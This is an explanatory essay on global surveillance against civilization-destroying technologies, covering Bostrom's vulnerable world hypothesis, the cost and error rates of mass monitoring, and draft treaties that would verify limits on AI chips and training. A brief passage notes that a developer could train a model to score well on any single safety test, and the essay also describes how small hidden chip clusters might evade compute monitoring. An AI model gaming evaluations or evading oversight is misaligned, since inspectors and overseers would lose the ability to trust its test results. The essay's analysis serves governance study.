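# Global Monitoring Against Civilization-Destroying Technologies and the Risk of Centralized Control

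## Why a world where attack beats defense seems to need monitoring

Global monitoring is a proposed response to civilization-destroying technologies that nobody knows how to defend against. Suppose a technology lets a small group, or one state, kill a large share of humanity, and no shield, vaccine or software patch works in time. Safety then depends on someone watching the people, materials or machines involved and being able to stop an attempt early. The idea is about as old as the atomic bomb. Most of the scientists who built the bomb favored schemes such as the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear energy under international control. Advances in biotechnology and artificial intelligence have since revived the idea. The obvious objection is that a body able to watch everyone and stop anyone would hold more power than any government ever has, and might never give it up.

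Arguments for monitoring start from the offense-defense balance, which scholars of war first developed for conventional and nuclear conflict. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* defines it as the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what stopping it costs the defender. If invading a mountainous neighbor costs three times as much as holding the passes, the ratio is 3:1 and defense has the advantage. If the neighbor has a long open coast, the ratio might be 1:2, which favors attack. In an offense-dominant world, destroying is so much cheaper or easier than defending that safety depends on stopping attacks before they start. The term "offense-dominant world" is shorthand, because the ratio changes with who is attacking whom and for what, and the essay mainly warns against talking as if one balance covered everything.

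Biology is the field where people most often think attack already beats defense, but the evidence is weaker than their confidence suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. In a War on the Rocks (2026) commentary, an RNA biologist whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine writes that adversaries can now design and deploy engineered threats in weeks, while traditional countermeasures can take years. The biologist also asks Congress to restore funding for mRNA research, and so has a reason to stress this gap. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also judge that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants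 the world to be able to halt advanced AI development.

The attacker's advantage may also be temporary, disappearing as investment grows. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both models, extra investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender once spending is high enough. Neither model covers pathogens, however.

### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

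In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with an alternative history of nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

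Szilard first thinks of secrecy, but it fails quickly. He can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he convinces President Roosevelt to close every physics department in the country, the dismissed physicists have time to wonder what the government fears. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell others. Scientists abroad also discover the method independently.

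A government might next try to confiscate the materials, but civilization can't function without metal. The government could ban glass, though shards would lie around for a long time, and people would hide batteries. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, governments would resort to paid informants, police raids on private homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. This is his optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, law and order collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

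Physics happens to make nuclear bombs expensive to build. The expense doesn't come from the energy they release: Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 as wholesale electricity. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, which shows that experts can badly underestimate the dangerous technologies nature allows.

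### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

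That condition is his description of today's world order, and it has three parts:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
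- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government, and plenty of lesser disasters might do that.

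Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even under present policing and governance. He sees a continuum between the two, and thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume the world is at the friendly end without having argued for it.

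### Dangerous individuals and frightened states

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a pathogen that kills billions after a year's work, one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

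Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would mean over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk by only something like 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given technology would require, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty about evenly across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual shrinks it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and this helps only if the number required falls between the old size and the new one. The chance of that is about a tenth if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and a twentieth if it covers six.

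In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have ordinary incentives to do so, even if they aren't fanatics. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Strategists widely attribute the relative stability of the later Cold War to secure second-strike forces, above all missile submarines, which meant that neither superpower could attack without facing retaliation. If submarines were easy to track, if one warhead could destroy others over a much wider radius, and if nobody could detect a launch in time to respond, whoever fired first would survive more or less intact. Two governments that both wanted peace could still end up in all-out war because each feared that the other was about to strike.

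Such a trap can form even where one side's defenses are good. In an example from The Course Correct, one country must spend three times as much to attack its neighbor as the neighbor spends on defense (3:1), while the neighbor can attack for a sixth of what defense costs the first country (1:6). Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, and according to the essay, any product below one pulls both sides toward attack. Strictly, such a product guarantees only that at least one side can attack for less than the other's defense costs, but that is enough to make the other side nervous.

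(Bostrom has two further types. In Type-2b, great numbers of people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases; in Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and disaster comes by accident. Neither bears as directly on monitoring.)

### Why lesser remedies fall short

Secrecy fails for the reasons Szilard ran into, and because someone else can always think of a suppressed idea. Deterrence works on people who mind being caught, so it does little against the apocalyptic residual, even if every perpetrator were certain to be punished. Between states, deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, which is absent by definition when a first strike is safe.

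Restraint in research is more promising. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, but he favors slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research. This gains time but does not solve cases where destruction stays permanently ahead of protection, and one state's caution achieves little if its rival continues.

These arguments show only that none of these measures is a general solution. Some can still work against particular technologies. Restricting materials wouldn't stop a weapon made from glass and batteries, but efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have gone fairly well because they could rely on fissile material being scarce. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. How much monitoring the world needs therefore depends heavily on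 which civilization-destroying technologies, if any, remain to be discovered.

Bostrom sees two remedies for the dangers that lesser measures can't handle. Against Type-1 dangers, he proposes extremely effective preventive policing, in which states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing mass destruction. In his illustration, the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears cameras and microphones. Against Type-2a dangers, policing at home does little and may make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their own populations. For these dangers, states need global governance, with an authority that can forbid the destructive use, order the weapons dismantled, and send inspectors with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to make sure nobody rebuilds them.

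Policing individuals would also require authority over states. If one person with a pathogen can kill billions, a single country that declines to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, endangers everyone else. Some outside power would have to make that country comply.

Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system of this kind. Building it would take years, while the warning time might be hours or days, for example if a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anyone could misuse it. He suggests that states might build the capacity early and leave it mostly unused, but concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could switch to total control.

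### Verification in place of defense

A milder possibility between rival states is verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreed rule, by means the other parties trust. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this matters so much in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). States that answer to no higher authority can cooperate if something binds them to their promises or, failing that, if each can detect a broken promise early enough to respond.

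Verification depends mostly on detecting violations "early enough." Let *b* be the time a cheater needs to get from the first violation to a decisive advantage, *d* the time the others need to notice, and *r* the time they need to respond. Verification protects them as long as *d* + *r* is smaller than *b*. Unlike a good defense, which keeps a country safe even after its rival has armed, good verification keeps it safe by making sure the rival never gets that far unnoticed. Inspectors have a chance where bomb material is slow and costly to make, because *b* is long, but almost none where anyone can build a bomb at home in an afternoon. The apocalyptic residual also doesn't sign treaties, so verification is mainly a substitute for defense between states.

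*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to AI. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip that can enforce agreed rules on how the chip runs or prove that they were followed. Rivals could use these devices to verify caps on model size, training data or total computation, and so stop any one state from getting too far ahead. According to the paper, the balance of power could still shift in other ways even if AI capabilities were fully equal. Still, this is the most hopeful version of the idea, because monitoring protects the balance.

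### The dilemma

Monitoring infrastructure consists of the sensors, records, analysis and staff that detect forbidden activity. Its operator, meaning whoever controls it, could be a person, an agency, a state or an international body. If the system is global and can stop every serious threat, the operator may also be able to use it against any serious rival.

That could lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and it could allow a great deal of variety beneath the top level. It is attractive because it can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states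 may be unable to solve.

A singleton is dangerous because, if it adopts a ruinous system, there are no other societies to check it. When one state among many adopts such a system, competitors may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology enters, and reformers can cite more successful societies. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress internal challenges so well that it became "perpetually stable".

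That would be lock-in, where an institution or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change, possibly for good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to think AI would make lock-in easier. A regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal, unlike human supporters, who can waver. With loyal AI and no competing states, a global government's constitution might last for an extremely long time.

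A balance of power guards against permanent domination by any one party, but in a world where attack beats defense, keeping the peace may require monitoring that ends that balance. Can monitoring be strong enough to prevent devastation without giving its operator a decisive and lasting advantage over everyone else? The vulnerable world hypothesis does not specify who the operator should be. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower could in theory satisfactorily fill the role by becoming dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

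Barnett and Scher have tried to rate AI policy scenarios by their risks, including misuse, war and harmful lock-in. They prefer an internationally monitored halt to frontier development, which they rate as low risk for misuse and war but middling for lock-in. They give today's light regulation the same rating for lock-in, so in their view a halt would reduce other dangers without increasing that one. These ratings are their judgments as advocates rather than measurements.

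Bostrom presents the hypothesis as a considerable reason for stronger policing and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance".

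## What would have to be watched, and how closely

How much a monitoring system has to see depends mostly on whether the dangerous technology needs an input that is hard to get. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can track those materials and mostly leave people alone. If a bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, there would be nothing left to monitor except what people do with their hands. No known weapon of mass destruction is that easy to make, but the extreme case is a useful place to start because Bostrom described the surveillance it would require in enough detail to quantify.

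### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom calls his design the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system. The tag has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions, and it continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

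If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, a vast office complex staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer over an audio link for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A small share of wearers ignore repeated warnings, and they face arrest or other penalties. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which would include most buildings and vehicles. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, since the cameras would capture whatever people typed and read.

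The design includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can remove faces and name tags and release them only when needed for an investigation. Other software and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a version in which 100 random citizens see an anonymized clip, and the authorities get the full one only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

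Much of the hardware for such monitoring is already in people's pockets. Garfinkel points out in *The Future of Surveillance* that people carry microphones, cameras and GPS receivers, and that governments already collect a very large and apparently growing amount of data about individuals.

Bostrom writes that if watching one person for a year cost about $140, watching everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, the total is about $1.15 trillion a year, which is less than 1 percent only if world GDP is above $115 trillion. At market exchange rates, world GDP was about $88 trillion when his paper appeared in 2019, so monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about 1.2 percent of it. World GDP has only recently reached something like $115 trillion. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, it was roughly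 $135 trillion in 2019 and is around $200 trillion now, which lowers the cost to 0.8 percent for 2019 and 0.6 percent today. The market-rate figure is probably fairer, since cameras, chips and data storage sell at world prices.

So "less than 1 percent" was a little optimistic in 2019 and is about right today. Either way, governments could afford it, since they already spend more than twice as much on their armed forces. But the burden would be very uneven. In a country with an income of $700 a head, $140 is a fifth of that income, and somebody else would have to pay. It's also far from obvious that $140 would be enough, since it comes to 38 cents a day for the device, data transmission, constant machine analysis, human review and the police response. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

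### How few mistakes it could make

Reliability is a much harder problem than cost. Suppose, in line with Bostrom's guess, that one person in a million would destroy civilization given the chance and can't be deterred. That is 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion. Suppose also that each of them tries once, that one success is enough, and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If the system misses a fraction *m* of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^8,200. Keeping that chance under 1 percent requires a miss rate of no more than about 1.2 in a million. A system that missed only one attempt in 10,000 would be extraordinary by police standards, but it would still have a 56 percent chance of letting at least one through.

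That is for a single round of attempts. If another 8,200 people tried every year, and each year carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, the cumulative risk would reach 50 percent in about 69 years.

These assumptions are rough. If only one in a hundred of the willing ever tried, there would be 82 attempts, and missing one in 8,000 would be good enough. If the weapon could destroy only a city, missing one attempt in a thousand would mean losing about eight cities, which would be horrible, but civilization would survive. It is probably too generous to assume that each attempt is missed independently, because once somebody finds a blind spot, others can use it too.

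The time an attempt takes matters a great deal too. Bostrom says that feasibility depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how visible the steps are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. If the work takes an afternoon, the system has to catch it almost perfectly at the first try. If it takes 100 days, and each day gives the system a fresh 13 percent chance of noticing, the overall miss rate is already close to one in a million. (Real days wouldn't be independent like this, since a plotter who has fooled the software on Monday will probably fool it on Tuesday.)

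The system can allow so few misses that almost nobody could be exempt. At one destroyer per million people, a group of 10,000 without tags would contain 0.01 destroyers on average, which uses up the whole 1 percent allowance. A country of ten million that refused to take part would contain about ten destroyers. Even the government and the people who run the system couldn't all be exempt, unless some other screening had made them much safer than average. Bostrom mentions a cheaper version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, but it has the same problem. The list would have to include practically all of the 8,200 destroyers, and nobody knows how to identify them.

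False alarms are far more common but easier to tolerate. Suppose the software raises one per 10,000 person-days, or one per person every 27 years on average. If it judges every waking minute separately, that is about one error in ten million judgments. Worldwide, it would still produce 820,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, about 17,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could review them all, fewer than many national police forces employ. In the jury version, each person on Earth would have to watch a stranger's clip about once every 100 days.

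The main difficulty is finding the true alarms among the false ones. If 8,200 attempts are spread over a year, there are about 22 a day, or one for every 36,500 false alarms. An officer who handles 48 alarms a shift would see a real one about every three working years, and people are bad at spotting things they almost never see. Each real attempt an officer dismisses counts against the same tiny allowance for misses.

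The obvious fix is to act on weaker suspicion, but that would imprison many innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to reach that ratio, officers would have to correctly dismiss more than 99.7 percent of false alarms. At that ratio, catching all 8,200 plotters in a year would put 820,000 innocent people in prison.

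*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that surveillance that is not extremely effective would not be worthwhile and may create a false sense of security. This seems right for weapons where one successful attack would destroy civilization. It's less convincing for weapons that destroy a city, because a system that stopped 99 percent of attempts would save most of the targeted cities, though people would still have to consider how else the system affected them.

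### Watching things instead of people

These numbers look much better if every dangerous project needs something that few innocent people own. In *Surveil things, not people*, Christiano (2018) starts from much the same worry as Bostrom, that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to destroy the world. He proposes putting sensors on the equipment and materials that make mass destruction possible, rather than having everyone wear them around their necks.

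Site inspection works only where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input or hub that everyone using the technology needs. Whoever controls the chokepoint can watch users or exclude them. Inspectors then have thousands of sites to check instead of billions of people, and they don't have to guess at motives. For example, they can enforce a ban on unregistered enrichment plants without knowing why someone is running one.

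DNA synthesis is a partial chokepoint in biology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, instead of customers buying their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could also check who their customers are, and laboratories could run background checks on staff who do certain kinds of work. The United States already vets people who handle dangerous pathogens, but he sees two gaps in arrangements like this. Someone who fails the checks can look for a laxer country, and the rules mostly cover samples of organisms, while the danger increasingly lies in information and technology.

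Advanced AI has a better chokepoint, at least for now, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make those processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory these chips use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives these figures and shows in detail what monitoring an input would involve.

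### A treaty about chips

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the draft in November 2025. It would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the ban.

The main limits are on how much computation can be used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic.

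| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports all code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

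The ban starts at less computation than developers were already using to train models in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit computation instead.

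People could evade a limit on computation by computing in secret, so the draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would break the rule by accident. Under favorable assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a hobbyist could do a small training run without asking anyone. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run would be very slow.

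Owners could keep their chips but would lose most of their privacy about them. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Even a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

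This is a lot of inspection, but there is precedent for it. By the draft's figures, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. That is far less equipment than 8.2 billion freedom tags.

Small hidden clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The cap in their draft is therefore well below the size they are confident agencies could detect. Sixty hidden clusters of 16 chips each would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days if they could work together without losing speed. Ordinary internet connections would currently slow them down, which is one reason the draft would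 also ban research on training across scattered sites.

That ban is part of a wider restriction on research, which extends the treaty beyond physical objects. The treaty would prohibit or control work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside organizations that might be doing restricted work. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

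The number of people affected depends on how much AI expertise would make someone subject to monitoring. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, or roughly one person in 120,000 worldwide. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could make an unexpected discovery.

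### A higher threshold

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scope, covering only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It leaves the choice of rules to governments and examines how they could check compliance with whatever rule they chose. The report, published in July 2025, draws on 18 expert interviews and existing literature. Several of the researchers work at RAND, a research organization.

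A state would first declare what it had done with its large AI data centers. Verifiers would then check that its models really came from the declared training and had the properties the rules demanded. They would also check that the declared work accounted for everything the known data centers did, and look for hidden ones. The report describes six "layers" of evidence for this:

- security features built into the chips;
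- devices that tap the traffic between chips, of which the flexHEG is one version;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Each of the six methods could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to beat all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress on unsolved problems. The other three could start with little preparation, and all are ways of learning from people. So for now, even a system for watching chips would depend heavily on watching the staff who run them. This works better for large projects, where many people have to keep the secret, than for small ones, where a handful of loyal staff might never talk.

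A state could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on operations several times over before reaching the scale that Baker's methods are meant to detect. At the speed assumed for that draft, a thousand H100s running for three months would perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost eight times the limit. Some versions of the on-chip features and network taps might also work at smaller scales, but the sensors probably wouldn't, because small violations would fall within their margin of error.

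### Whether narrow monitoring can stay narrow

A limit that doesn't affect ordinary people today may soon affect them. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI ability to a third each year. If that continued, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, which the draft bans, would take 10²² in a little over four years and fall into the range the draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, because after two and a half years one H100 could do the work of the original 16. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced a sevenfold saving by itself.

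Cheaper hardware would also increase the number of people who have to be watched. If the price of computing power halved every two years, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $16,000 after a decade, and many hobbyists could own one.

In the forum discussion of *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, a critic argues that watching data centers will fail if researchers learn to train models over the internet, and expects the surveillance proposals "to simply become more invasive when this happens". That prediction depends on politics as well as technology, since governments could instead give up on monitoring or accept the risk. But a government that had justified monitoring by the danger of extinction would find it hard to stop once that danger had spread.

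Some proposals deliberately exempt home computers. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller systems because checking them would require more precise methods and would intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. They set their threshold at thousands of current high-end chips, without fixing it to the chips of 2025, because the industrial computing power of one year may be consumer-grade in a later one. The threshold therefore rises as technology improves, and home computers can stay exempt indefinitely.

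A monitoring threshold that rises over time is mostly safe between rival states. Each wants to know whether the other is pulling ahead, and pulling ahead at the frontier always takes a very large data center. But a lone attacker doesn't need to be ahead of anyone. If a model is capable enough to help one person make a catastrophic pathogen, it is no less dangerous once it fits on a laptop, unless defenses have improved in the meantime. A rising threshold would leave such a model unwatched just when most people could run it.

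Scher and colleagues chose a fixed threshold and tried to freeze the technology around it. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable. Their draft therefore restricts researchers so that everyone else's computers can be left alone. The freeze would have to be very effective. Even if it slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual pace, training that the draft now bans would drop below the monitored range after about 17 years, and they want a halt that could last for decades. They expect some adjustment, and would let the treaty's technical body lower the limits if necessary, for example from 16 chips to 8.

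Monitoring may also have to extend from the training of AI to its everyday use. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, limits on new training no longer contain the danger. Inspectors would then need to know how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues describe as harder and more invasive. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to make this urgent. That judgment is less reassuring now, because models have become far more capable and do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. No one can recall models that developers have released for free download, and the draft limits only further training of them.

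Chip monitoring need not end in a High-tech Panopticon. The yearly threefold gain is an average over past progress and may slow. Chips could remain a useful chokepoint for many years if the rules concern rivalry between great powers. The case for expecting wider monitoring is strongest where the feared user is an individual, because the input must then stay scarce in absolute terms, and technology keeps making it cheaper.

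### Political support for verified limits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will for their treaty. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Later that year, however, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and building up to the full treaty.

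Baker and colleagues saw lawmakers in both countries backing away from stricter rules because each side feared falling behind the other. The two governments had found a little common ground in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge included no inspections and no limit on AI capabilities. Meanwhile, Washington had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. These controls use the same chokepoint as the MIRI treaty, but one state runs them for its own ends. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could replace some of these blanket bans if buyers could prove what they were using the chips for.

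Governments could also agree on rules about finished models. In one example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test their most advanced models regularly for risks to international security. In another, they would have to stop developing a model, or hold it back from large-scale use, while it posed unmanageable risks. Unlike a cap on computation, a standard for what a model may do would not become looser as algorithms improved. But inspectors would have to examine the models themselves rather than just count chips.

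The tests are also a weak point. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing measures of risks and safeguards are limited, and a developer could train a model to do well on any single measure. Inspectors would probably have to run many different tests on each company's strongest models, which are among the most valuable secrets in the industry.

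## How monitoring gives power to whoever runs it

Inspectors who test a company's strongest AI model to check compliance with a treaty also learn how good the model is, and probably something about how it works. Nearly all monitoring produces such extra knowledge. How much power monitoring gives its operator depends on which of the system's four functions the operator controls. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, seals, payment records or chips. Interpretation turns the data into a claim about what someone is doing. Judgment determines whether the conduct breaks a rule and what should happen next. Enforcement carries out that decision, whether by arrest, exclusion or bombing.

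Each function is fairly weak without the others. Until August 1949 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, but it couldn't see what the Soviet Union was building. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful, but it couldn't enforce the ruling. The United States rejected it and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

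Sensing, interpreting, judging and enforcing give an operator much more power in combination than separately. An operator that both senses and interprets can make accusations nobody else can check. If it also judges and enforces, it can act on those accusations before anyone tries to check them. In the High-tech Panopticon, one organization performs all four functions, and the freedom officer who interprets a feed also decides how to respond.

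### Learning where the weapons are

Monitoring is most dangerous when it shows the operator where a rival keeps its retaliatory weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states sign so few arms treaties partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to make an attack easier.

The United States gained an advantage in the Cold War by tracking Soviet submarines, but that advantage depended on the Soviet Union not knowing about it. From the 1950s the US Navy laid chains of microphones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS. Early Soviet missile submarines were noisy enough for SOSUS to detect at long range, and American attack submarines could then follow them. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* trailed one for 47 days. The Soviet Union learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval communications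 specialist who began selling it secrets in the late 1960s. It built quieter submarines, and as its missiles gained range it kept more of its submarines in defended waters close to home.

Tracking most of a rival's force isn't enough for a safe first strike, because a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the operator has a 90 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Improving the chance for each from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of locating all ten to about 90 percent, a larger gain than the first 90 points of coverage provided.

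Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better sensors and more accurate missiles have made nuclear forces easier to destroy. They estimate that an American land-based missile had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74 percent chance in 2017. For a submarine-launched missile, the chance rose from 9 to 80 percent. Accuracy was the main obstacle to destroying silos, since they don't move. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to find, but Lieber and Press argue that finding them has become easier because sensors are sharper, are carried on more kinds of platform, and send data faster to the people who choose targets. The defender can still respond with decoys, tunnels and jamming, and no leader could rehearse the attack. Their argument therefore shows that retaliation is less certain than it used to be, but not that a first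 strike would be safe.

They also warn that deep cuts in nuclear arsenals could be risky, and the same arithmetic shows why. If the operator can locate each launcher with 99 percent probability, it has a 37 percent chance of finding all of a hundred launchers and a 90 percent chance of finding all of ten. A disarmament treaty that shrinks arsenals and continuously tracks the remaining weapons could therefore make the world less stable. Occasional visits to factories are much safer in this respect, because knowing where a launcher was built is little help in finding it later.

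### Accusing, escaping the ban and finding opponents

An operator can also use its position against rivals. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on an informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American officers had hardly been able to question. He later admitted that he had lied. The United States controlled the evidence but failed to convince most of the council. It was able to invade anyway because it also controlled enforcement.

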